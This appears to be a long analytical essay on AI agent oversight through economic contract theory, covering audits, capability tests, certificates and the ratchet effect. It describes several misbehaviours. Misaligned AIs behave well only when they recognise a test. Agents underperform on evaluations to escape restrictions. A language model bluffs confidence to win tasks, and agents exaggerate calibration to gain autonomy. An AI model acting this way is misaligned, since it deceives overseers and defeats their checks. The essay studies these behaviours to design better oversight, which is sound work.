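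If the overseer could see the system's type, it would set the limit at 1 − *b*, or leave the system unrestricted if the system couldn't spend that much anyway. With a bias of 0.25, the limit is 0.75. It restrains the system whenever the right amount is above 0.5, because the system would otherwise spend more than 0.75. The right amounts between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so no other limit would be better for those cases overall.

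Suppose there are two equally likely systems, a basic one with a capability of 0.8 and an advanced one with a capability of 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4.

| | Basic system is more biased | Advanced system is more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal limits (basic, advanced) | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.60 |
| Average loss with ideal limits | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Best limits when the advanced system can underperform | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.71, 0.71 |
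| Average loss with those limits | 0.042 | 0.047 |

If the basic system is more biased, the test works perfectly. The advanced system would gain nothing by underperforming, since that would lower its limit from 0.90 to 0.60. The basic system would gain from the higher limit but can't pass the test. Without a test, the overseer would have to set one limit for both, and the overseer's loss would be 0.047.

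If the advanced system is more biased, the overseer would like to limit it to 0.60. But the system can fail the test on purpose and get the 0.80 limit meant for the basic system. The overseer therefore can't lower the limit as scores rise. Its best option is to set both limits at 0.71, the same limit it would have chosen without a test, so testing doesn't help it.

Bergemann and colleagues prove the same results for a continuous range of capabilities. The overseer does as well as if it could see each system's capability when bias falls with capability, but a single limit for all systems is best when bias rises with it. If systems of middling capability are the most biased, the overseer may have to give a range of them the same limit, but it can relax the limit for the most capable systems, which can prove that they are not in the middle.

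The running example resembles the favourable case, because a high score shows that the agent is reliable and earns it more autonomy. Tests for dangerous capabilities resemble the unfavourable case, because a high score brings tighter restrictions. A system that wanted freedom would therefore have a reason to fail them on purpose (the next section looks at whether real systems do this). An overseer can't use the model to work out which case applies, because the model assumes that the overseer already knows exactly how bias varies with capability, while real capability tests measure capability but not bias.

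### Checking only some of the claims

Checking every claim can be expensive, and often the overseer doesn't need to. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies an investor who can't see how much a firm has earned without paying for an audit. If the firm could choose between several repayments without an audit, it would always choose the smallest, so the unaudited repayment must be a fixed sum. The firm can pay less only if an audit confirms that it earned too little to pay that sum. The best contract looks like an ordinary loan, in which outsiders examine the firm's books only if it goes bankrupt.

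The overseer can likewise audit only the claims that benefit the developer. It doesn't need to audit a developer that says its agent is unreliable and accepts human approval of the agent's actions.

Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule about when to audit. In the running example, autonomy for 1,000 tasks is worth 1,000 to the developer. Suppose an audit always exposes an unreliable agent. If the only penalty for a false claim is being denied autonomy, the developer loses nothing by making one, so the overseer must audit every claim. With a fine of 1,000, auditing slightly more than half of the claims deters false ones. With a fine of 9,000, slightly more than a tenth is enough. Larger fines reduce the number of audits needed, but only if developers can pay them.

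Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, show how to limit checks without fines or payments. In their model, several candidates want the same thing, and each alone knows how much the overseer would gain by giving it to them. Suppose a company will choose one of two developers' agents to handle customer refunds. Each agent is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the company, and checking an agent costs 8.

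The company's best policy is to name one developer as the favourite. If the other developer claims a value below 40, the favourite gets the job without a check. If the other claims more than 40, the company checks whichever developer claimed more and gives that developer the job if the claim is true. Neither developer can gain by lying, because the favourite's claim matters only when the company will check the winner, and the other developer can never win without a check.

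At a claim of 40, the company is indifferent between two options. It can give the favourite the job unchecked, which is worth 50 on average, or it can pay 8 for a check and take the better agent, which is worth 58 on average before the price of the check.

| Company's policy | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Choose one agent without checking | 50.0 |
| Always check the higher claim | 58.7 |
| Name a favourite and check only if the other claims more than 40 | 60.8 |
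| Know both values without checking | 66.7 |

A more expensive check raises the cut-off. If a check cost 18, the other developer would have to claim at least 60 before the company checked anyone.

Ben-Porath and colleagues also find that, other things being equal, the candidate that is more expensive to check is more likely to be the favourite. This makes sense if the cost of checking is fixed, as in their model. But a developer that could make its agent harder to audit would have a reason to do so, so an overseer using this rule should first require every developer to give the same access.

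Checking after the decision is less effective. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a similar contest in which the overseer verifies the winner's claim afterwards and can impose only a limited penalty. With many candidates, the overseer does best to draw the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and some of those below it. It doesn't try to pick the best candidate because the penalty is too small to stop candidates from exaggerating.

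### A cheap signal before an expensive check

An overseer can also use a cheap test to decide when to pay for a better one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an AI provider that can secretly answer with a cheaper, worse model. The customer first sees a free, rough signal of quality, such as the length of the answer. An *adaptive contract* states which signals will lead her to pay for a full inspection and how much the provider will earn in each case.

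The cost of inspection can cancel out the entire gain from using a good model. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces an answer worth 2 to the customer. A bad model costs nothing to run and produces a worthless answer. The free signal is the same for both, and an inspection costs 1. To get the good model, the customer has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, so her net gain is zero.

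She could spend less on inspections by choosing answers at random. If she inspected one answer in ten and paid 10 whenever she found that the good model wrote it, the provider would still earn 1 on average, but inspections would cost her only 0.1 per answer. If she inspected one in 100 and paid 100, they would cost 0.01. She could always save more by inspecting less and paying more, so no contract is the best one, and few providers would accept a tiny chance of a very large payment. She would also be tempted to skip the inspections, because she pays the provider only when she inspects. Saig and colleagues therefore consider customers who can't commit to a rate of inspection, and contracts in which an inspection can only reduce the payment. Either restriction ensures that a best contract exists, and random inspection can still sometimes save money.

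One test of adaptive contracts used data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The provider could choose among three older OpenAI models, and the free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. Under the best adaptive contract, the customer paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it, but inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for each that was better than the reference answer. The customer gained $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't adapt.

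That figure depends on the assumption that an answer better than the reference is worth $2. Saig and colleagues also assume that the provider chooses only which model to use. A real provider that knew the contract could also tell its model to write longer or shorter answers.

The second case, on fixing software bugs, uses a signal that is harder to manipulate. The customer runs two tests on the provider's work and can then pay for eight more. If tests are cheap, she should run the other eight when the work passes both of the first two. If they cost more, she should run them only when the work fails both, which happens less often with a good model. If they are very expensive, she should never run them.

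### When the AI can't tell a test from real work

We have assumed so far that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real work. A misaligned AI system, one whose aims conflict with the overseer's, could behave well whenever it recognised a test and badly afterwards. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies an overseer that prevents this by making the tests look exactly like the real task and erasing the AI's memory after each test.

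In the model, an overseer that deploys the AI gains *G* if the AI behaves well and loses 1 if it behaves badly. An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the overseer. Once deployed, a misaligned AI gains *R* by behaving badly and loses 1 by behaving well. If the overseer doesn't deploy the AI, both get nothing. The overseer can't punish the AI or restrict what it does after deployment.

Since the AI can't tell one occasion from another, it has to choose a single probability *p* of behaving well on all of them. Suppose the overseer runs *N* tests and deploys the AI only if it behaves well in every one. A misaligned AI will never be deployed if it always behaves badly, but if it always behaves well, it will be deployed without ever pursuing its own goals. The misaligned AI's expected payoff is *p*ᴺ × [*R*(1 − *p*) − *p*], which is highest when *p* is *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

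| Number of tests | Good behaviour per test, *R* = 1 | Chance of passing all, *R* = 1 | Good behaviour per test, *R* = 9 | Chance of passing all, *R* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 49% | Almost 0 | 88% | 0.2% |

With more tests, a misaligned AI behaves better in each one, but the overseer also has more chances to catch it, and the overall chance of catching it always rises. An AI with more to gain from misbehaving will behave well for longer, so the overseer needs more tests to screen it out.

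#### What depends on commitment

Sometimes the overseer gains more by deploying misaligned AIs that behave well most of the time than by screening them out. Suppose *G* and *R* are both 4 and half of all AIs are misaligned. A misaligned AI would accept deployment even if it had to behave well up to 80% of the time. An AI that behaved well 80% of the time would be worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 = 3 to the overseer, compared with 4 for an aligned one. The overseer can get close to this by running very many tests and promising to deploy any AI that behaves well in at least a set share of them, slightly below 80%. It would then gain about 3.5 on average, compared with 2 if it deployed only aligned AIs.

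This works only if the overseer can commit to its rule. If the overseer gained from deploying even a misaligned AI, it would want to deploy every AI regardless of the test results, and a misaligned AI that expected this would always behave badly. Without commitment, the misaligned AI therefore behaves well just 20% of the time, which makes deploying it worth 0 to the overseer. The overseer gains 2 on average, as much as if it had screened the AIs perfectly.

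Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers its tests but doesn't know how many there will be. The overseer draws the number at random, so any task might be the real one. If the overseer can commit to following the draw, this works as well as erasing the AI's memory. But the draw will sometimes require the overseer to deploy the AI at a point where a misaligned one would certainly behave badly. An overseer that can change its mind will refuse to deploy it then, unless it was willing to deploy the AI without any tests, so the tests don't benefit such an overseer.

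| Overseer's best average gain, *G* = *R* = 4 | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't remember its tests | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| AI remembers its tests, but their number is random | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Developers do remember how often an overseer has tested them. If the developer, rather than its agent, might misbehave, the bottom row applies, and surprise audits depend heavily on commitment.

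#### Clues and other limits

The AI might notice small differences between tests and real work and use them as clues to which one it is in. Chen and colleagues prove that an overseer who can commit in advance can still screen out almost every misaligned AI with enough tests, provided that every clue the AI might see also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. A misaligned AI has to behave badly after at least one of the clues, because otherwise it would gain nothing from deployment. If that clue keeps appearing in tests, the overseer will eventually catch the AI.

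But the number of tests needed can rise steeply. Suppose *R* is 1 and some detail is present in all real work but in only 1% of tests. The AI's best plan is to behave well whenever the detail is missing and 30% of the time when it is present. It then has a 3% chance of passing all of 500 tests. Without such a detail, five tests were enough to reduce that chance to 1.3%.

If the detail never appears in tests, even a million tests won't help. An AI that can be sure a task is real is therefore more dangerous than one that often suspects a test. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance, so overseers can't assume that an AI will mistake their tests for real use.

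The overseer must also be able to simulate the task, grade it and keep it from having real consequences during the test. Chen and colleagues give the example of proving a mathematical conjecture, where a correct answer is easy to verify. They are more doubtful about valuable work that involves long-term planning. An overseer could hardly simulate two years of running a company, and might not be able to tell whether the AI had run it well.

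### Certificates and how they age

If every customer has to check agents for itself, some will check too little. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how carefully to verify the result. The worker weighs the effort of checking against their own losses from a mistake, which may be smaller than their employer's, so they can rationally check less than the employer would like. In the model, a tiny difference in two workers' ability to spot errors can lead one to verify the AI's output and the other to accept it unchecked.

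An outside body could check agents once for everybody, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes with its autonomy certificates. The body would run its own tests to confirm the developer's evidence, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang call an *autonomy case*. They suggest that a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluator METR, or a company could do this.

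One proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy is an *assisted evaluation*, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, a user gives it more help in each round until it reaches the target. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This would give the overseer some information about reliability, since an agent that needs help to reach a 99% success rate shouldn't be working alone.

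Granting autonomy depends on an agent's restraint, which is harder to verify than its ability. An agent can't fake the ability to complete a task, but it can ask for approval throughout the tests and stop asking afterwards. Tests can therefore expose a lack of restraint but can't confirm that an agent will keep asking once deployed. The certifying body would need disguised tests or technical limits that the agent can't bypass.

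The other objection is that a certificate describes the agent as it was when it was tested. Renewing the certificate after each change would address this, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest a faster procedure for minor updates. But somebody has to decide which updates are minor, and a small change to a model can change its behaviour a lot. The certifying body also has to find out about the change, which is difficult if providers can switch models secretly, as Saig and colleagues assume.

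In the running example, passing the audit raised the overseer's belief that the agent is reliable to 83%. Suppose the developer updates the agent every month, and each update has a 10% chance of making a reliable agent unreliable. The overseer's belief drops to 75% after one update, 67% after two, 61% after three and 55% after four, just below the level that justifies autonomy. An annual certificate would be out of date for most of the year, and the overseer would have to pay for a new audit every few months.

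## Why a good record may not show a reliable agent

Between audits, the overseer has little evidence except the agent's record at work. The earlier calculations with Bayes' rule assumed that an agent fails as often after a trial as it does during one. Sceptics doubt this because a developer whose agent is promoted on its record has a reason to improve the record, and can do so without improving the agent.

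### Extra effort before promotion

In the 20-task trial, a clean record earns the agent the right to do 100 tasks without approval. Suppose the developer of an unreliable agent can cut its failure rate from 10% to 1% by making an extra effort on each trial task. The developer might pay staff to correct the agent's work before the overseer sees it, or run the agent several times and submit the best answer. This raises the chance of a clean trial from 12% to 82%, which is worth about 70 to the developer, or 3.5 for each of the 20 tasks. The developer will therefore make the effort if it costs less than 3.5 per task.

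If every developer with an unreliable agent makes the effort to have it imitate a reliable one during the trial, reliable and unreliable agents complete the trial equally often. A clean record then leaves the overseer's belief that the agent is reliable at 50%. Developers stop making the effort once the overseer promotes the agent, and the overseer loses 1 on each of the next 100 tasks if the agent is unreliable. The trial is still useful if some developers can't make the effort. A clean record justifies autonomy as long as fewer than about three-quarters of the unreliable agents have developers who do.

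The entry fee also protects the overseer less. A fee of 40 kept unreliable agents out because they would probably fail the trial. With the extra effort, they have the same 82% chance of passing as reliable agents, so the developer profits from entering them if the effort costs less than about 2.1 per task.

A developer whose effort costs more than 3.5 can still imitate for part of the trial. At a cost of 5 a task, it does best to make no effort on the first 12 tasks and, if the record is still clean, to make the effort on the last eight, when a failure would lose a prize it has nearly won. Its agent then passes 26% of the time instead of 12%. An overseer that suspects this should watch the early tasks more closely than the late ones.

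The overseer can change the rules to make imitation less worthwhile, but reliable agents bear some of the cost.

| Rule | Imitation pays if effort costs less than | Autonomous tasks a reliable agent can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 20-task trial, then 100 autonomous tasks | 3.5 a task | 82 |
| 20-task trial, then 10 autonomous tasks | 0.35 a task | 8 |
| 100-task trial allowing three failures, then 100 autonomous tasks | 0.97 a task | 98, after 80 more supervised tasks |
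| 20-task trial, then 100 autonomous tasks that end for good at the first failure | 0.7 a task | 52 |

A smaller promotion discourages imitation because the developer gains less from it, but only if it doesn't lead to a larger promotion later, which the developer would also count as a gain. The drawback is that a reliable agent must then complete 20 supervised tasks to get about eight autonomous ones.

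A longer trial deters imitation because the developer has to keep up the effort for five times as long. Reliable agents pass it more often, but they wait longer for autonomy. If the overseer made up for the wait by raising the prize to 1,000 tasks, the developer would benefit from imitation whenever the effort cost less than 9.7 a task.

Permanent demotion is hard on reliable agents, which have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tasks. But under this rule, an imitator that stopped making the effort after promotion would lose its autonomy after ten tasks on average, so the promotion would be worth 10 to it instead of 100. Any developer that finds imitation worth the effort during the trial therefore has a reason to continue afterwards.

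### Confidence claims that win work

An agent can also influence which tasks go on its record. If it claims to be confident, it gets the task and a fee but risks a visible failure. If it admits doubt, nobody sees how it would have done. Arghal and colleagues study this choice over two periods, with one task in each.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. In the version used for the experiments, an able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able one finds 20% easy. Both succeed on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and only the agent knows whether a given task is easy or hard for it. An honest agent reports this truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it more in fees. A completed task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it herself costs 0.50 and delegating it costs 0.10, so she should delegate when the chance of success is above 60%. Compared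 with doing it herself, delegating an easy task gains her 0.25 and delegating a hard one loses her 0.45.

If she believed every report, strategic agents would bluff, because she would take a failure for one of the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong. How often they bluff depends on how much they would lose from a failure. Suppose she initially thinks the agent is as likely to be honest as strategic, and as likely to be able as not. If strategic agents always claim confidence, two-thirds of confident reports come from easy tasks. Delegated tasks then succeed 62% of the time, which is just enough for her to delegate. But if she sees a failure in the first period, the success rate she expects after another confident report drops to 45%, and she stops delegating. Since a bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time, the agent earns a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. An impatient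 agent accepts that risk and bluffs on every hard task, while a patient one bluffs on only some of them. If a patient agent always bluffed, it would lose too much from a failure. It doesn't stop bluffing altogether because she would then put any failure down to bad luck, and it would gain by bluffing again.

When the user starts out trusting the agent more, she keeps delegating even after a failure. Strategic agents then bluff on every hard task, however patient they are. A good record builds trust, so it can lead a strategic agent to exaggerate more. In equilibrium, an agent can do the reverse and claim to find an easy task hard only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest, and an agent that does this also bluffs on some hard tasks.

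#### A language model as the agent

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b play the agent. They told it its true chance of success, what the user believed about it, how to weigh the two fees, and that it was able and strategic. Across 4,000 trials, covering 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, it claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and, as mentioned earlier, 56% of hard ones. Because the prompt instructed it to maximise its fees, the result is good evidence that a model can work out that bluffing pays, but weak evidence that models bluff unprompted.

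In cases where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on only 72%, apparently because it underestimated how likely the user was to accept a confident report. Its average estimate was 68%, when she was certain to accept. The bluffing rate on hard tasks also varied with the wording of the prompt, ranging from 62% to 86% under four other versions, compared with 56% under the original.

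The exaggeration also appeared on real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. Inside the game, its average confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, roughly doubling the gap between them. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. The experiments did not establish why accuracy fell.

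#### What a sophisticated user can recover

This kind of reporting can leave the user slightly worse off than if she had no agent. Suppose a strategic agent is offered 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. If it reported honestly, the user would delegate the easy tasks and gain 12.5. If it reports as the language model did, she delegates about 49 easy tasks, which gain her about 12.3, and 28 hard ones, which lose her about 12.6.

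Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who takes reports at face value in both periods loses 68% of the gains from delegation. The average loss is smaller because some agents are honest. A sophisticated user, who knows how strategic agents report and how common they are, can reject confident reports when too many of them are bluffs. This recovers 29% of the loss, or about 20 of the 68 percentage points. Nobody can recover the other 48, because once the agent makes the same claim about easy and hard tasks, a user who knows that it bluffs still can't tell which tasks are hard.

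The 68% figure depends partly on an assumption. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first period and assumed that strategic agents always claim confidence in the second, as the theory predicts. Two-thirds of the loss occurs in the second period, and the loss would be smaller if strategic agents kept bluffing at the rate measured in the first.

### Underperforming to avoid restrictions

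In the cases so far, agents or their developers tried to look better than they were. When a high score brings tighter restrictions, they have an incentive to look worse. Tian derives how far an agent will underperform in that case (Proposition 12).

An agent with capability *η* chooses its performance *a* in an evaluation, which can be anything from 0 up to *η*. Falling short of its capability costs it ½(*η* − *a*)². The result affects the overseer's deployment decision with probability *ω*. If it does, the overseer deploys the agent with probability *d* − *νa*, so each extra unit of performance lowers the chance of deployment by *ν*. Otherwise the overseer deploys it with probability *d*. Deployment is worth *B* to the agent, multiplied by a discount factor *δ* because it comes later. The agent therefore maximises

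−½(*η* − *a*)² + *δB*(*d* − *ωνa*).

If the agent lowers its performance slightly, its expected gain from deployment rises at the rate *δBων*. The cost of falling short rises at the rate *η* − *a*, which is zero at full performance and grows as the agent does worse. The agent keeps lowering its performance until the two rates are equal, so its shortfall is

*η* − *a* = *δBων*,

unless its performance reaches zero first. The shortfall is proportional to how strongly the result restricts later deployment, and it disappears if the result has no effect.

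Suppose the agent's capability is 0.8, deployment is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and *ν* is 0.5. If the overseer ignores the score, the agent performs at 0.8. If the score counts half the time, it performs at 0.575, and if it always counts, at 0.35. The evaluation is equally precise in all three cases, but the more the overseer intends to act on a raw score, the less it learns from that score about the agent's ability.

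In this model, the shortfall is the same for agents of different capabilities, so an overseer that knew it was 0.45 could correct for it by adding 0.45 to every score above zero. This correction fails if agents value deployment differently. An agent with a capability of 0.6 that valued deployment at only 0.4 would have a shortfall of 0.18 and score 0.42, ahead of the more capable agent, which scores 0.35.

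### Calibration against autonomy

As explained earlier, rewarding an agent for accurate confidence reports doesn't keep it honest if high confidence also earns it autonomy. Lovén and colleagues treat this as part of a wider conflict between three aims:

- *Helpfulness*: the agent always picks the most valuable action.
- *Calibration*: its stated confidence always equals its true chance of success.
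- *Autonomy*: it never needs approval.

Their *trilemma* is that an agent can fully achieve any two of these aims, but not all three.

Suppose the overseer lets the agent act alone whenever it reports at least 95% confidence that an action will succeed, and the best action on some task has a 90% chance of success. If the agent picks that action and reports 90%, it must ask for approval. If it reports 95%, it can act alone but is no longer calibrated. If it switches to a less ambitious action that is 97% likely to succeed, it can report honestly and act alone, but it is less helpful.

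The argument assumes that the agent knows its chance of success, that the overseer sees only the report, and that on some tasks the best action falls below the threshold. An agent can be both calibrated and autonomous only if a safer action also always exists. The trilemma alone isn't very worrying, since the overseer set the threshold to deny autonomy on tasks where no action meets it, but exaggerated reports are a greater problem.

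If the overseer knows how much the agent gains from autonomy, it can allow for the agent's exaggeration. Suppose it wants to approve only actions with at least a 90% chance of success. Under the squared-error scoring rule described earlier, an agent will exaggerate by up to 5 percentage points if autonomy is worth 1/400 of the weight on accuracy. The overseer should then require a claim of at least 95%. The agent will claim exactly 95% for actions with a true chance between 90% and 95%, but for actions below 90%, the penalty for claiming 95% would exceed the gain from autonomy. The overseer therefore approves the right actions even though many of the reports are false. But if autonomy is worth more than 1/100 of the weight on accuracy, the overseer will approve some actions that are less than 90% likely to succeed even if it requires a claim of 100%. The method also requires autonomy to be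 worth the same on every task, which is unlikely.

The agent's record may not expose the exaggeration. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success on half of its tasks and 93% on the other half, and claims 96% on all of them. Its overall success rate will match its claims, and it will pass a 95% threshold every time, although the tasks with a 93% chance should have gone to a human. Lovén and colleagues define calibration task by task for this reason. Cruder exaggeration can be detected, but only after many tasks. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, it takes roughly 300 tasks to tell a 90% success rate from a claimed 95%, and roughly 1,000 to tell 92.5% from 95%.

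Their main experiment used a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which gave up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words in its answers. A program then chose the answer with the highest payoff. When the payoff rewarded only accurate confidence, choosing among 32 answers halved the average squared error. Adding a large bonus for clearing the approval threshold raised the error by 41%. On hard questions with a 70% threshold, about two-thirds of the chosen answers cleared the threshold by no more than ten points, compared with about a fifth when there was only one answer to choose from.

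The program applied the payoff formula directly and had the correct answers. The experiment is therefore evidence of how a system that maximised such a payoff would behave. No one has yet tested whether ordinary training produces such systems.

#### Resolving the conflict through commitment

Lovén and colleagues propose that the overseer commit in advance to a list of actions that the agent may take alone. The agent acts alone only if its best action is on the list and its true chance of success meets the threshold. It passes everything else to a trusted delegate, such as a human expert, and always reports its confidence truthfully. Helpfulness and calibration are then perfect, and autonomy falls by the share of tasks the agent hands over.

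This works only if the delegate does each task as well as anyone could. Reviewers who approve 97% of requests, like the Claude Code users mentioned earlier, would probably fall short. This also requires technology that stops the agent from departing from the rules. The agent would still gain by exaggerating, so the proof assumes enforcement instead of deriving it from the agent's incentives. An overseer can enforce a list of permitted actions by withholding access to everything else, but it can't enforce honest confidence reports this way because it doesn't know the agent's true chance of success.

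Another proposal is to have a separate critic, rather than the agent, report confidence. The critic has no incentive to exaggerate because it gains nothing from the agent's autonomy, but it has to estimate the agent's chances of success as accurately as the agent does. Small errors matter most near the approval threshold, where they let through actions the overseer wanted to stop.

### What good behaviour is worth while it lasts

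The overseer's losses come from failures. If a developer keeps its agent's failure rate down to 1% only so that the agent keeps its promotion, the agent does no more harm than one that fails at the same rate without that incentive. Good behaviour that depends on the incentive is still valuable, and the overseer can try to make it last.

In the earlier variant of the example, a developer can cut its agent's failure rate from 10% to 1% by spending 0.2 a task on monitoring. Suppose the agent has earned 100 autonomous tasks, and the overseer will notice any failure and permanently end its autonomy. The developer then keeps monitoring until only three tasks are left. Monitoring the third-last task would reduce the chance of failure by 9 percentage points and protect autonomy worth 1.9, a benefit of 0.17, which is less than the 0.2 spent. Over the 100 tasks, the overseer gains about 49 on average.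 Without the threat of demotion, the developer would stop monitoring immediately, and the overseer would lose 100 with the same agent.

If there is no known last task, the developer doesn't have this reason to stop monitoring. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proves that an AI agent working for the same user over a long period can sustain high effort only if it values the continuing relationship enough, and that stronger verification lowers how much it must value the relationship. The same pattern appears in the running example. If the overseer notices every failure, the developer keeps monitoring as long as each task has at least a 74% chance of being followed by another. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of failures, that chance has to be at least 95%.

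It is less clear whether such incentives affect an AI agent directly. In 240 runs with two language models, Su found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. Changing the resources allocated to them raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at almost five times the cost. The developer usually decides what to spend, so the prospect of promotion may work mainly by influencing the developer. But a model can exaggerate its confidence without extra resources, and the model in the confidence game did so when it had information about what a confident report would earn.

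Competition can improve agents' performance without helping the overseer choose between them. Tian describes two identical agents competing for one future deployment. Each agent's chance of winning rises with its own performance and falls with its rival's. Both perform better than they would without the contest, by an amount proportional to how strongly performance affects the decision. They perform equally well, so each wins half the time. After the overseer awards the deployment, nothing in the model gives the winner a reason to keep performing well.

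Good behaviour also stops when failures no longer have consequences. For example, after 31 clean tasks, an overseer that follows Bayes' rule will forgive one failure. A developer that knows this can stop monitoring until the first failure, monitor for long enough to rebuild the record, and then stop again. The agents in the confidence game exploited trust in the same way when a failure would not ruin their reputations.

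Permanent demotion prevents that cycle, but it can't deter an act that is worth more to the developer than all of the agent's future autonomy. A monitored agent earns its developer 0.8 per task and lasts 100 tasks on average before its first failure, so even an unlimited supply of tasks is worth only 80. If the agent gained access to something its developer could misuse for a gain of more than 80, the threat of demotion would not deter the developer, and the agent's record until then could look exactly like a reliable agent's.

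## Can the overseer keep its word?

The threat of permanent demotion makes developers monitor their agents only if the developers believe it. Even a monitored agent fails eventually, and the overseer will then have good reason to think the failure was bad luck. If the monitoring continued, the overseer could gain 0.8 on every further task by forgiving the failure, so it will be tempted not to carry out the threat.

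Several other schemes also require the overseer to do something that it will later want to avoid.

| Scheme | What the overseer must do | Why it may not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Extending autonomy by Bayes' rule | Whatever looks best after each task | No conflict |
| Penalty for each failure | Collect the penalty | It might bankrupt a useful supplier |
| Supervised track | Pay developers of unreliable agents | They have already revealed their type |
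| Trial with an entry fee | Refuse autonomy after a failure | Only reliable agents enter |
| Tian's staged contract | Keep control low for developers that report low values | It knows their values after the first report |
| Random audits | Keep paying for audits | Fines have made the claims honest, so audits find nothing |

### The ratchet effect

The supervised track pays the developer of an unreliable agent 500 over 1,000 tasks. Once the developer has chosen this track, the overseer can save the 500 by cancelling the payment, and will still refuse autonomy, leaving the developer with nothing. A developer that foresees this will claim that its agent is reliable and take the autonomous track, where it expects 0.5 a task even after penalties. Developers of reliable and unreliable agents then both choose the autonomous track. An overseer that doesn't keep the penalties itself loses 0.1 a task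 on average, and does better to withdraw the menu and require approval for everything.

Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and they first studied it in planned economies. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole consider a central planner who revises a firm's incentive scheme after seeing how the firm performs. If beating this year's target means a higher target next year, a factory's manager has a reason not to beat it.

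Laffont and Tirole study a regulator that can't make promises about the second of two periods and a firm that is free to quit. They show that no first-period scheme, however generous, gets every type of firm to reveal its type. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (2020) notes that this result applies to a continuous range of types.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a firm's cost per unit could be 40, 41, 42 and so on, and only the firm knows which. If the first year reveals the firm's cost, the regulator will pay exactly that cost per unit for 100 units in the second year. A firm with a cost of 40 that pretended in the first year to have a cost of 41 would make a profit of 100 in the second. To get it to reveal its true cost, the regulator has to make its first-year contract worth at least 100 more to it than the contract for firms with a cost of 41.

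But a firm with costs of 41 can also sign the better contract, collect the money and quit after a year. That contract appeals less to this firm only because each unit costs it 1 more to produce. To deter the firm, the better contract must require at least 100 more first-year units than the firm's own contract, which is as much as the entire second year's output. Each step down in cost adds another 100 units, so with ten cost levels, the firm with the lowest costs would have to produce at least 900 more units in the first year than the firm with the highest. Smaller steps don't help, because reducing the cost difference to 0.1 shrinks the reward for lying and the deterrent by the same factor. The regulator ends up letting firms with different costs sign the same contract.

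A longer relationship doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri study a firm and a worker who may deal with each other forever under short-term contracts. When productive workers are rare enough and both sides are very patient, the firm offers every worker the same contract.

The problem is easier to fix in the running example because there are only two types. The overseer could pay the 500 in advance, or leave it with a third party, so that it couldn't cancel the payment later. It would then have to stop the developer of a reliable agent from collecting the 500, withdrawing and applying for autonomy under another name. Reputation can also help. If the overseer has no other way of telling agents apart, the menu is worth 150 to it per developer over 1,000 tasks. An overseer that expects at least four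 more developers will therefore lose more than the 500 it saves by cancelling a payment, provided that the later developers hear about the cancellation. A regulator is more likely to be in this position than a customer who needs one agent.

#### Promises that both sides want to break

A court can hold the overseer to a payment, because the developer will sue for it, but it won't stop the two sides from changing the terms when both want to. Under Tian's contract, a developer whose type stays at 0.4 forever never gets more control than 0.07. Both sides could gain if the overseer raised control to 0.87 in the second period and charged for it. But a developer of type 0.5 that posed as a 0.4 would then expect to gain about 0.087 in every later period, compared with 0.007 under the original contract. It would therefore have a much stronger reason to lie at the start.

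The trial with an entry fee has the same weakness. After an unlucky failure, the developer wants its autonomy and the overseer wants to grant it, so neither will object if they ignore the rule. Such a rule needs an enforcer that gains nothing from waiving it, such as a legislature or an independent safety board.

### Raising the stakes gradually

An overseer that can't bind itself to a promise can still learn whom to trust by starting with low stakes. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies two partners who decide together how much is at stake between them, while neither knows whether the other will cheat. According to *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), the 1999 paper and a 2002 sequel show that trustworthy partners, however rare, can always build lasting cooperation by starting small.

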